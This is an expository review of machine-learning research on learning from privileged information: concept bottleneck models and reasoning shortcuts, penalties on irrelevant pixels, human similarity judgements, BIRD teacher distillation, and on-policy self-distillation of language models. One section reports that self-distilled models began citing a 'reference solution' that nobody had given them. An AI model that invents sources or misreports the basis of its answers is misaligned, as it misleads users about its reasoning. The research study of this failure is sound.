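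Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested for this by blacking out parts of images. Hiding the tail should change a model's tail-colour score, and hiding an unrelated part should not. The table gives the average change in a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Images and model | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
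|---|---|---|
| Toy shapes, standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes, probabilistic bottleneck | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Birds, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which part was missing. The species-wide labels probably encouraged this.

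Raman and colleagues see promise in newer designs such as the probabilistic bottleneck, which represents each concept with a measure of uncertainty. But on birds, its scores barely changed when the relevant part was blacked out, so it must be getting the tail colour, for example, from something other than the tail. It did better on everyday scenes, where hiding the relevant object had three times the effect of hiding another one.

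Maps showing which pixels most affect a score also support this conclusion. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for leg colour did not highlight the legs, and those for wing pattern highlighted the whole bird. They caution that such maps may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the blackout test is stronger evidence.

Concept detectors can depend on irrelevant parts of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. In the toy images, the shape in each position was independent of the others, so the rest of the image was no help in identifying it. Seven-layer detectors got every concept right, yet Raman and colleagues could change their scores almost completely by altering only irrelevant pixels. Shallower networks were less vulnerable, even with the same number of parameters. The alterations were chosen to fool the network, so ordinary photographs may never trigger this weakness.

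Including more combinations of concepts in training helped most in these experiments. It made a detector's score vary less between images with the same true value, but it requires finding or making unusual examples, such as birds with red bodies and brown tails. Neither weight decay, which penalises large weights, nor training on deliberately altered images solved the problem without reducing accuracy. Raman and colleagues tested the more varied training sets only on familiar kinds of images, so the effect under a shift is still unknown.

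### Concepts with swapped meanings

In some systems, developers write the rule from concepts to target by hand, and the network learns the concepts from target labels alone. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should. If developers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive into pedestrians.

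Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the concepts are wrong but lead to the right answer on all the training data. The smallest case has two binary concepts and the rule XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the model reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True concepts | Predicted concepts | XOR, true | XOR, predicted | AND, true | AND, predicted |
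|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets every XOR answer right, so no amount of XOR data can expose the error. If the task changes to AND, which gives 1 only if both concepts are 1, the model gets two of the four inputs wrong.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count such solutions. Let $\alpha$ map the true concepts $g$ to the predicted ones, and let $\beta$ be the fixed rule. The number of solutions that fit the target labels is

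$$\#\{\alpha:\ \beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}.$$

For XOR, the model can read each of the four pairs of bits correctly or as the other pair with the same answer. That gives $2^4=16$ solutions, only one of which is intended. If the model has to read each bit without seeing the other, only two solutions remain, reading both bits correctly or flipping both.

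Concept labels break the tie by fixing how the model reads the labelled pairs. The number needed depends on how freely the model can combine its inputs:

| Pairs with concept labels | Solutions if the model sees both bits together | Solutions if it reads each bit separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Here a labelled pair means enough labelled images of that combination for the model to read them all correctly. If the model is unrestricted, the number of combinations to label doubles with each added binary concept and exceeds a million at 20 concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) likewise concludes that concept labels can remove many shortcuts, but that ruling out all of them takes a substantial number of labels.

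Reading each concept separately is therefore an easy and powerful remedy where the input allows it. In a three-bit version of XOR, Marconato and colleagues found that this restriction cut the share of models that learned a shortcut from 100% to zero. Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share concepts. If the model above also had to get AND right, it could no longer flip both bits. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one type of model had an F1 score on the concepts, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0 out of 100 when it learned only to add the digits and 99.8 when it also learned to multiply them. But suitable extra tasks may be hard to find.

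On real driving scenes, concept labels raised the concept score from 39 to 60 but lowered the score for choosing the right action from 71 to 68. The concept score stayed low partly because left turns were poorly annotated. These experiments measured concept quality on the same kinds of examples as in training, so they don't show that better concepts led to better decisions on examples that differ from the training data.

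If no remedy is available, a model can at least be uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over the readings that fit the data equally well. For the input 0, 0, that would mean 50% on 0, 0 and 50% on 1, 1. A model that predicts each bit independently can't represent this distribution. Giving each bit a 50% chance of being 1 would also put 50% on the wrong XOR answer, so training pushes the model to commit to one reading without evidence for it.

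### When the final layer learns too

Concept bottleneck models usually learn both the concepts and the rule that maps them to the target. This allows many more wrong solutions, or shortcuts, than when the rule is fixed. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

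They prove that training on target labels alone can identify both the concepts and the rule, but only under strong conditions:

- The input must determine the true concepts, which fails if a bird's legs are behind a branch.
- The true concepts must determine the target.
- Spreading probability over concept combinations that lead to different answers must not make the final layer more confident than it would be with the better of those combinations.
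- No shortcut that assigns each input a definite set of concepts may fit the training data.
- The model must fit the training distribution as well as possible.

The model then gives the right answer even for combinations of concepts missing from training. There are no such shortcuts when the model predicts the sum itself, reads each digit separately, and sees every pair of digits in training. In that task, a bottleneck trained without concept labels scored 0.99 out of 1 on the concepts.

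The theorem identifies concepts only up to their names and order. A model that swaps 0 and 1 in both bits of the XOR task still satisfies it, because its final layer works equally well with the new names. Anyone reusing the concepts for AND would first have to work out what each value meant, though a few labelled examples might be enough.

Concept labels alone can still leave the final layer free to learn the wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models to predict whether a sum was odd, using pairs of two odd digits, two even digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. They then tested them on even digits followed by odd ones:

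| Concept labels | Final layer also trained on true digits | F1 on familiar pairs | F1 on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

One shortcut is to reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second number from the first. The result is 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for the other training pairs, so the shortcut gets every training answer right. For the new pairs, in which an even digit comes before an odd one, the result is −1, which never occurred in training, and the model gets them wrong. Concept labels stop the model from merging all odd digits into one concept, but the final layer can still learn a rule that works only for the digit order used in training.

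Training the final layer directly on true digits and their answers fixed most of the problem. This needs no extra annotation where concept labels already exist, and training a bottleneck independently works in much the same way. But when Bortolotti and colleagues gave the final layer the true digits of the new pairs, it scored only 0.69 on average, with large differences between runs, so it had not reliably learned the intended rule. In a version of the task without missing pairs, they also tried several remedies that need no labels, including making the model reconstruct its input. None improved the concept or rule scores, although one stopped the model from merging different digits.

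### When the concepts are not enough

The best treatment for a cancer may depend on whether it has spread, which a biopsy of the original tumour might not reveal. In this example from Parisini and colleagues, a bottleneck limited to concepts from the biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks, lacks information needed to choose the treatment. If other evidence in the input helps to predict the treatment, the model can learn to encode that evidence in the concept scores. A doctor who then corrects the score for tumour aggressiveness may unknowingly erase information about whether the cancer has spread.

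Mahinpei and colleagues produced this effect with three independent concepts and a target that was 1 if at least two were present. They labelled only two. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model given the true values of the two labelled concepts scored 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, because its two concept scores also carried information about the third. An extra unlabelled unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes learned the labelled ones instead. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

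If a model has a side path, meaning a direct connection from input to target, it no longer has to encode in the concepts the information that their labels leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that information about the target can then reach the prediction without passing through the concepts. Koh and colleagues note that correcting a concept then no longer reliably corrects its whole influence on the prediction, because the side path may be using the same concept.

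The side path can also restore the shortcut that the bottleneck was supposed to block. If the concepts narrow a photograph down to a crow or a raven, the side path can learn to tell the two apart by the background. It may even learn to do the whole task itself. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier work in which concept embedding models, whose vectors have room for such extra information, identified birds about as well after developers removed up to 90% of the concepts.

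Adding the missing concepts avoids the side path, but it requires more annotation, and someone has to know what is missing. Keeping a strict bottleneck without them lowers accuracy. After Parisini and colleagues removed some of the bird concepts, even a classifier given the true values of the rest reached only 84% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full set. Koh and colleagues suggest penalising the side path for using information that the concepts already contain, but leave this to future work. The penalty might not stop the model from using the background, because the background is not one of the concepts.

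## Supervising where a model looks and what it treats as similar

People can also guide a model without naming concepts. They can mark the part of an input that matters, for example by outlining a bird or highlighting a phrase, or they can judge which inputs are alike. Marking doesn't have to take extra work, since an eye tracker can record where a radiologist looks while reading x-rays as usual. But people also look at things that don't matter, so gaze is a noisier mark than an outline.

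### A penalty on irrelevant pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a network for depending on anything that annotators have marked as irrelevant. They measure this dependence with the input gradient, which is how fast the network's output changes as one input value changes slightly. Their loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

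The first term is the ordinary training loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$. The last term discourages large weights $\theta_i$. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an annotator marked input value $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant values instead of enlarging those of relevant ones because nobody knows how large a relevant gradient should be.

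A linear model with two features shows what the penalty does. Suppose $x_1$ describes the bird and $x_2$ the background, and in every training photograph both are $+1$ for robins and $-1$ for crows. The model's probability of "robin" is $p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If annotators mark the background as irrelevant, the gradient in the penalty is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p+\log(1-p)\big]=(1-2p)\,w_2,$$

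so each photograph adds $\lambda_1(1-2p)^2w_2^2$ to the loss. Three pairs of weights give these results:

| Weight on bird, background | Probability of the right answer in training | Penalty per photograph, divided by $\lambda_1$ | Probability of the right answer with backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 98% | 0 | 98% |
| 2, 2 | 98% | 3.7 | 50% |
| 0, 4 | 98% | 14.9 | 2% |

The ordinary loss is the same for all three. The term for large weights is smallest for the even split, because $2^2+2^2$ is less than $4^2$. With a large enough $\lambda_1$, the penalty makes the model use the bird, even though no training photograph shows a robin on a crow's background. Makar and colleagues' penalty on labelled shortcuts would need some such photographs.

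### Successes on planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues first tested the penalty on small coloured images that could be classified equally well by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and three pixels at the top all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the top-pixel rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some. Over a wide range of weaker penalties and fewer marked images, the network learned a mixture of the two rules.

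A harder test added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the network got about 96% right, as did a network trained on digits without squares.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to set because developers normally choose such constants by accuracy on held-out data, and here the held-out data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger penalty lowered the network's accuracy to chance.

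### Better maps without better predictions

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found little sign in real x-rays that models generalize better when they rely on the right region. They had set out to confirm this effect, which would be expected if relying on the wrong region causes poor generalization. They used attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the model's answer.

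One of their tasks was to detect enlarged hearts in chest x-rays from two medical centres. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre, and in testing 90% came from the other. The researchers marked the edges of the image as irrelevant, because the centres' images differed there. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the x-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

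Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five ways of using the marks:

- The control, "shuffled background", trains on images whose irrelevant pixels are in random order, then tests on whole images.
- ActDiff trains on whole images but penalises any difference between the network's internal representations of the whole image and the shuffled one.
- The adversarial method has a similar aim, but trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and the classifier to fool it.
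- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- The last is Ross and colleagues' penalty.

The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the most influential pixels, divided by their combined area.

| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
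|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but ranked patients no better than chance. ActDiff ranked them best, with slightly worse maps than ordinary training. For hearts, shuffling the backgrounds gave the highest average AUC without improving the maps, although the results varied a lot between runs. Both maps and AUC improved on a synthetic dataset, where the task was to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in the corner.

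The marks themselves were often useful. Four of the five methods greatly improved on ordinary training for pneumonia, though none reached the AUC of 0.76 that ordinary training achieved when the direction of the beam did not predict the disease. Ross and colleagues' penalty, which had been very effective on planted squares, helped with neither task. Using marks can also make a model worse when there is no shortcut to remove. When disease was equally common at both centres, ActDiff reduced the AUC on the heart task from 0.93 to 0.63.

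These results may overstate how well the methods work, because Viviano and colleagues tuned them on data with the same reversed correlation as the test data, and developers seldom have such data. The datasets were also small and the shifts large, so maps and accuracy might be more closely related in other settings.

### Why a good map can mislead

An input gradient measures only the effect of a slight change to a pixel, so a neural network, unlike a linear model, can rely on the background without being penalized for it. Suppose a network gives a score of 4 whenever the background feature is above zero and −4 whenever it is below, with a steep jump in between. In training the feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, where a slight change has no effect. The gradient and the penalty are therefore zero, although the network uses only the background.

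The model can also rely on a misleading feature inside the right region. Suppose light reflected from the background tints the bird's feathers. The tint is inside the outline, so a model can use it to fit every training photograph without being penalized. Something similar may have happened with pneumonia, because the direction of the beam changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders. Viviano and colleagues suggest such shortcuts inside the marked region as one explanation for their results.

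Maps can also look bad when a model generalizes well. In the task of counting crosses, the network trained on shuffled backgrounds could not have learned that the box predicted the answer. It generalized correctly, but its maps still highlighted the box. A filter that has learned to detect the edges of crosses may also respond to the edges of a box.

### Highlighted words and written reasons

The same kind of penalty works for text, with highlighted words in place of outlined pixels. *ER-Test* (2022) points out that earlier studies had mostly tested such models on familiar data, and the few OOD tests were small and narrow. It proposes using entirely new datasets, contrast sets (in which small edits change the correct answer), and functional tests (which each check one ability, such as handling negation). A model might pass one kind of test and fail another. For example, a model that ignores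 a film's name when judging a review may do better on reviews of new films but still misread "not good".

Annotators can also explain their answers in words. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, tested whether such explanations steer a language model away from a shortcut. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and the label depended on which of two particular numbers appeared more often. A second pair of numbers acted as the shortcut. The model received the correct pair with every list in testing as well as training, which is more help than privileged information would give it. It still got only about 75% right, which it could do by answering yes whenever either pair met the condition. This happened even when the shortcut pair did not predict the label in training.

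A person might read two numbers after the list as an instruction to count them, but the model treated them as two more numbers in the input. It did learn to use a fuller explanation, which gave both pairs, with a code in the list indicating which was right, and it then got more than 99% right. This worked only when the shortcut did not predict the label, so the explanation did not help when it was needed.

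Hase and Bansal also tried three real datasets, one of them with about 549,000 written explanations. For each new input, their model retrieved explanations of similar training examples, but this didn't improve performance on any of the datasets. The results show that telling a model which feature matters may not help if it hasn't learned to interpret that information. They don't show that penalties based on highlighted words fail, because these experiments used explanations as inputs.

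### Turning similarity into a training target

In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and choose the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gave neural networks the same task. A network represents each image $i$ as a vector $z_i$, and the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is $S_{ij}=z_i^\top z_j$. The network's odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair.

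To train on human choices, developers turn the three similarities into probabilities,

$$q_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}},$$

and minimise $-\log q$ for the pair that people left together. In an example from Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, the images show a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on features such as background colour. Suppose a model's similarities are 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for cat and starfish. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.245\approx1.41$. Training lowers it by moving the fox closer to the cat and both of them away from the starfish. Nobody has to tell the model what a mammal is.

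Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, applied this to large vision models. They had 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, but these covered only 1,854 images. Models trained directly on the choices overfitted and usually became worse at other tasks. The researchers therefore used a teacher:

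1. They trained a linear transformation of a large vision model's vectors to match the human choices, including how divided people were. The model's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Chance is 33%, and 67% is about the most that disagreement between people allows.
2. This teacher then made the choices for 10 million new sets of three, drawn from more than a million photographs. Two images in each set came from one cluster of similar images and the third from another.
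3. They trained other vision models to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

### What the human judgements add

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the resulting models by training a simple classifier on their vectors. When the classifier had one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Every model improved on four tests in which the training and test images show different members of the same category. In one test, the classifier learns "dog" from breeds such as Dalmatians and then has to recognise poodles. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that vision models tend to get wrong.

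The results for other shifts were mixed. Average accuracy rose by 1.8% on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, and by 1.4% on drawings and sculptures, but some of the strongest models became slightly worse. SigLIP2, a newer model, either did not improve or lost accuracy on tests of this kind. Human judgements about which objects belong together are more relevant to recognising a new breed of dog than to recognising objects in a blurred image.

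A control used the same teacher without the human choices. Its students showed most of the same improvement in one-shot accuracy, so that improvement came mainly from the large teacher and the method of copying it. The human choices added a small but statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and they mattered much more for agreement with people. One model's agreement rose from 35% to 47% with the ordinary teacher and to 60% with the human-aligned one.

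The control did not cover the tests with new breeds, so the evidence for the human contribution there is indirect. The teacher's underlying model improved after training on the new data, and on one test some students did better than the teacher, which would be surprising if they were only copying what the teacher already knew.

Similarity judgements might also help with the bird problem. Asked to pick the odd one out from a robin against the sky, a thrush in a forest and a gull against the sky, people would probably choose the gull, while a model that relies on backgrounds would choose the thrush. Training on people's choices could therefore encourage a model to use the bird even if each species always has its own background. But the model could still memorise which types of background belong together. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test a shortcut that predicted the label perfectly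 in training.

### Copying structure from a robust model

The structure a student copies doesn't have to come from people. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, take it from a teacher model that already behaves as developers want. Teacher and student process the same batch of images, and the student minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,(1-\mathrm{CKA}),\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|V^\top U\|_F^2}{\|U^\top U\|_F\,\|V^\top V\|_F}.$$

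The rows of $U$ and $V$ are the teacher's and student's vectors for each image, after subtracting the average vector, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. The models' vectors can therefore have different numbers of entries, and the models can be trained to recognise different classes.

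In the main experiment, teachers learned to recognise images despite 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise. Students trained only on clean images from a dataset with more classes. Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested the students on clean images and on four other kinds of corruption. When teachers trained on 10 classes guided students learning 100, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points. This closed 33% of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted images, compared with 16% for the next best method. Copying the structure also worked better than copying the teacher's activations. The method also helped a student 25 times the size of its teacher.

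Across 432 teacher-student pairs, the best predictor of success was how well the teacher's features kept their predictive value under corruption. This predictor and two measures of how useful those features were for the student's task together explained 74% to 85% of the variation in students' robustness. Developers can measure all three before training a student.

Results for language models are weaker. When small GPT-2 models taught larger ones to answer questions, adding BIRD helped in three of six combinations, hurt in one and made no difference in two. The 2026 version by Pogoncheff and Beyeler also reports better safety behaviour from combining BIRD with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

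BIRD and the control in Muttenthaler and colleagues' experiment both suggest that a good teacher can improve generalization without human similarity judgements. People still influence the BIRD teacher by deciding which corruptions it should learn to ignore. Pogoncheff and Beyeler warn that a student may copy its teacher's biases and other faults.

### When the annotation is worth its cost

Marks are most useful when the shortcut is clearly separate from the relevant region and developers have no examples that contradict the shortcut. Because 50 marked images were enough in an easy case, developers can start with a small batch and measure accuracy on images without the shortcut before marking more. Improved maps alone don't justify more marking. Developers who already have outlines should also try simply replacing or shuffling the backgrounds in training, which for hearts did at least as well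 on average as any of the penalties. Collecting marks is a poor use of effort if the shortcut also changes the relevant region, especially if a doctor has to make them.

Similarity judgements are better suited to new members of familiar categories. They are easy to try for everyday photographs, because the human choices are public and Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their trained models. For x-rays or satellite images, developers would need to collect new judgements. Before doing so, they should try training a model to copy a strong teacher without human judgements, since that produced most of the one-shot improvement.

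BIRD needs no new human labels if a suitable teacher exists. Making a teacher is easy when a program can generate the training examples, as it can for blur and noise. It is much harder for a quality such as honesty, because developers would first have to train a teacher that is reliably honest.

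## Training language models with solutions, hints and feedback they will not see later

A language model can act as its own privileged teacher. Developers put a worked solution in the model's prompt and train the same model, without the solution, to match the resulting next-word probabilities. Several groups independently proposed this method, called on-policy self-distillation, in early 2026.

This approach is meant to avoid the weaknesses of two common methods. Fine-tuning on written solutions trains a model to continue text it did not write, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, but it usually gets one grade for a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers could grade every step instead, but labelling the steps is expensive.

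### One model in both roles

The version that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied to mathematics works as follows:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher is the same model with its original weights. It receives the problem, a reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing, but gives its probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's answer.
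3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

With $x$ for the problem, $x^*$ for the solution and $\hat y$ for the student's answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(x,x^*)}\,\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,x^*,\hat y_{<n})\,\Big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\Big)\right],$$

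where $\hat y_{<n}$ is everything the student wrote before position $n$.

Suppose the problem is 12 × 15 and the student writes two tokens, "180" and then "So". To keep the sums short, let there be only two possible tokens at each position:

| Position | Possible tokens | Student | Teacher | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "180" or "170" | 60% or 40% | 95% or 5% | 0.33 |
| 2 | "So" or "Wait" | 70% or 30% | 95% or 5% | 0.20 |

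The loss is the average, 0.27. Reducing it makes "180" more likely, as the developers want. It also makes "Wait" less likely, and "Wait" is how the student starts to check its work. The teacher can skip the check because it has the solution, but the student will need to check its work on the next problem.

### Feedback and actions in place of solutions

The privileged information can also be feedback on what the student wrote. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review by Robert and Qader (2026), describes a variant by Hübotter and colleagues called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The student writes a program, a computer runs it, and any error message goes into the teacher's prompt. The teacher then rescores the program token by token, so it can lower the probability of the token that caused the crash. SDPO requires a way to run the code but no reference solutions. On a set of programming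 problems, it reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem.

For agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, the privileged information can be a record of what a stronger model did. Companies often hide their best models' reasoning and show only the actions, so in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher only the stronger model's successful actions, such as looking up a customer by email and then fetching the order.

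Their main method, π-Distill, trains the teacher as well as the student, because small models often can't make good use of such records at first. Both roles share one set of weights, and the teacher carries out the tasks. Training maximises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi_T}[R(o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)\Big)+(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{student}},$$

where $o$ is an attempt at the task and $R(o)$ its reward. The first part rewards the teacher for succeeding while staying close to what the student would do. The second, $J_{\text{student}}$, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's successful attempts without the record.

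On travel-planning tasks held out from training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded 24% of the time before training and 44% after π-Distill. Reinforcement learning alone reached 28%, and fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, reached 32%. Penaloza and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation with a reward added, which reached 38%. The π-Distill result came from setting $\alpha$ to 1, which trains only the teacher, so the student improved only because it shared the teacher's weights.

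### The gains in mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on three sets of competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives the average percentage correct:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distilled, step 100 | Self-distilled, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
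| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The best-known result from this work is the smallest model's rise from 36.7 to 43.9 on AIME 2025. The 43.9 comes from the best checkpoint, at step 50, and by step 100 the score had fallen to 41.1. The "best" columns use the highest score on each contest separately, so no single checkpoint may have achieved the average. When the best scores are compared, self-distillation beats GRPO clearly for the smallest model and by less than a point for the other two.

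Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a rise of 7.2 points means about two more problems solved. Zhao and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over 12 attempts per problem. But Robert and Qader point out that even a random training signal can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models, an effect absent in two other model families.

Self-distillation uses far less generated text than GRPO. Zhao and colleagues' method needed one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight of up to 16,000. The saving in computation is smaller. Robert and Qader cite a comparison at an equalised budget in which a step of self-distillation took 20.6 seconds and a step of GRPO took 11.2.

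### Referring to a solution that is not there

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images and text, and found that it began to cite solutions nobody had given it. On a statistics problem, it wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation". Such references became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on validation problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

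The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting level. When a separate, larger model without privileged information did the teaching, the divergence fell throughout. This fits the result from the string task that training can't remove the part of the loss that depends on information the student cannot recover. Yang and colleagues prove the same decomposition for language models and use it to explain the decline. They split the update from a problem with solution $r$ into two parts,

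$$g(r)=g^*+\delta(r),\qquad \mathbb E_r[\delta(r)]=0.$$

The useful part, $g^*$, moves the student toward the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The other part, $\delta(r)$, is specific to one solution. As the student approaches the average, $g^*$ shrinks toward zero but $\delta(r)$ does not, so later updates consist mostly of $\delta(r)$. Yang and colleagues argue that these updates gradually teach the student to guess the solution from the problem.

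The mathematics shows that the noise persists, but not that noise with an average of zero must do harm. The noise also doesn't seem necessary to explain the phantom references. Every teacher prompt contains a reference solution, so the teacher is probably more likely to mention one whatever the problem is. That tendency is part of the teacher's average behaviour, so a student that copied the average perfectly would pick it up. Penaloza and colleagues noticed something similar: words such as "hint" had very high divergence in their runs. Penalising these words made little difference to final performance, so removing the references may not fix whatever else has gone wrong.

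In Yang and colleagues' remedy, a reward for correct answers determines whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the privileged teacher determines only by how much. With this method, accuracy kept rising after ordinary self-distillation had begun to decline, and ended 4.69 points above the untrained model's, averaged over five benchmarks.

### A teacher with no reason to hesitate

Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions a model finds. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Robert and Qader report results by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model became slightly more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but with 16 attempts it solved about five fewer problems in every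 hundred.

In that experiment, the teacher saw a correct answer drawn at random from the student's own successes. If 90% of a model's successes on some problem use algebra and 10% use geometry, the teacher sees an algebraic solution nine times out of ten, and the geometric method slowly disappears. The self-distilled model found fewer distinct solutions than one trained with GRPO, but its individual tokens were more random, so a developer who tracked only token randomness would have missed the loss of variety.

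Models that reason at length before answering can lose accuracy when trained with privileged information. Robert and Qader report that Kaur and colleagues tested five such models and found relative losses of up to 17%, equivalent to a score falling from 60 to 50. Ordinary instruction-following models improved with the same information. A full solution helped most when answers had to be short, but the effect reversed as the length limit rose.

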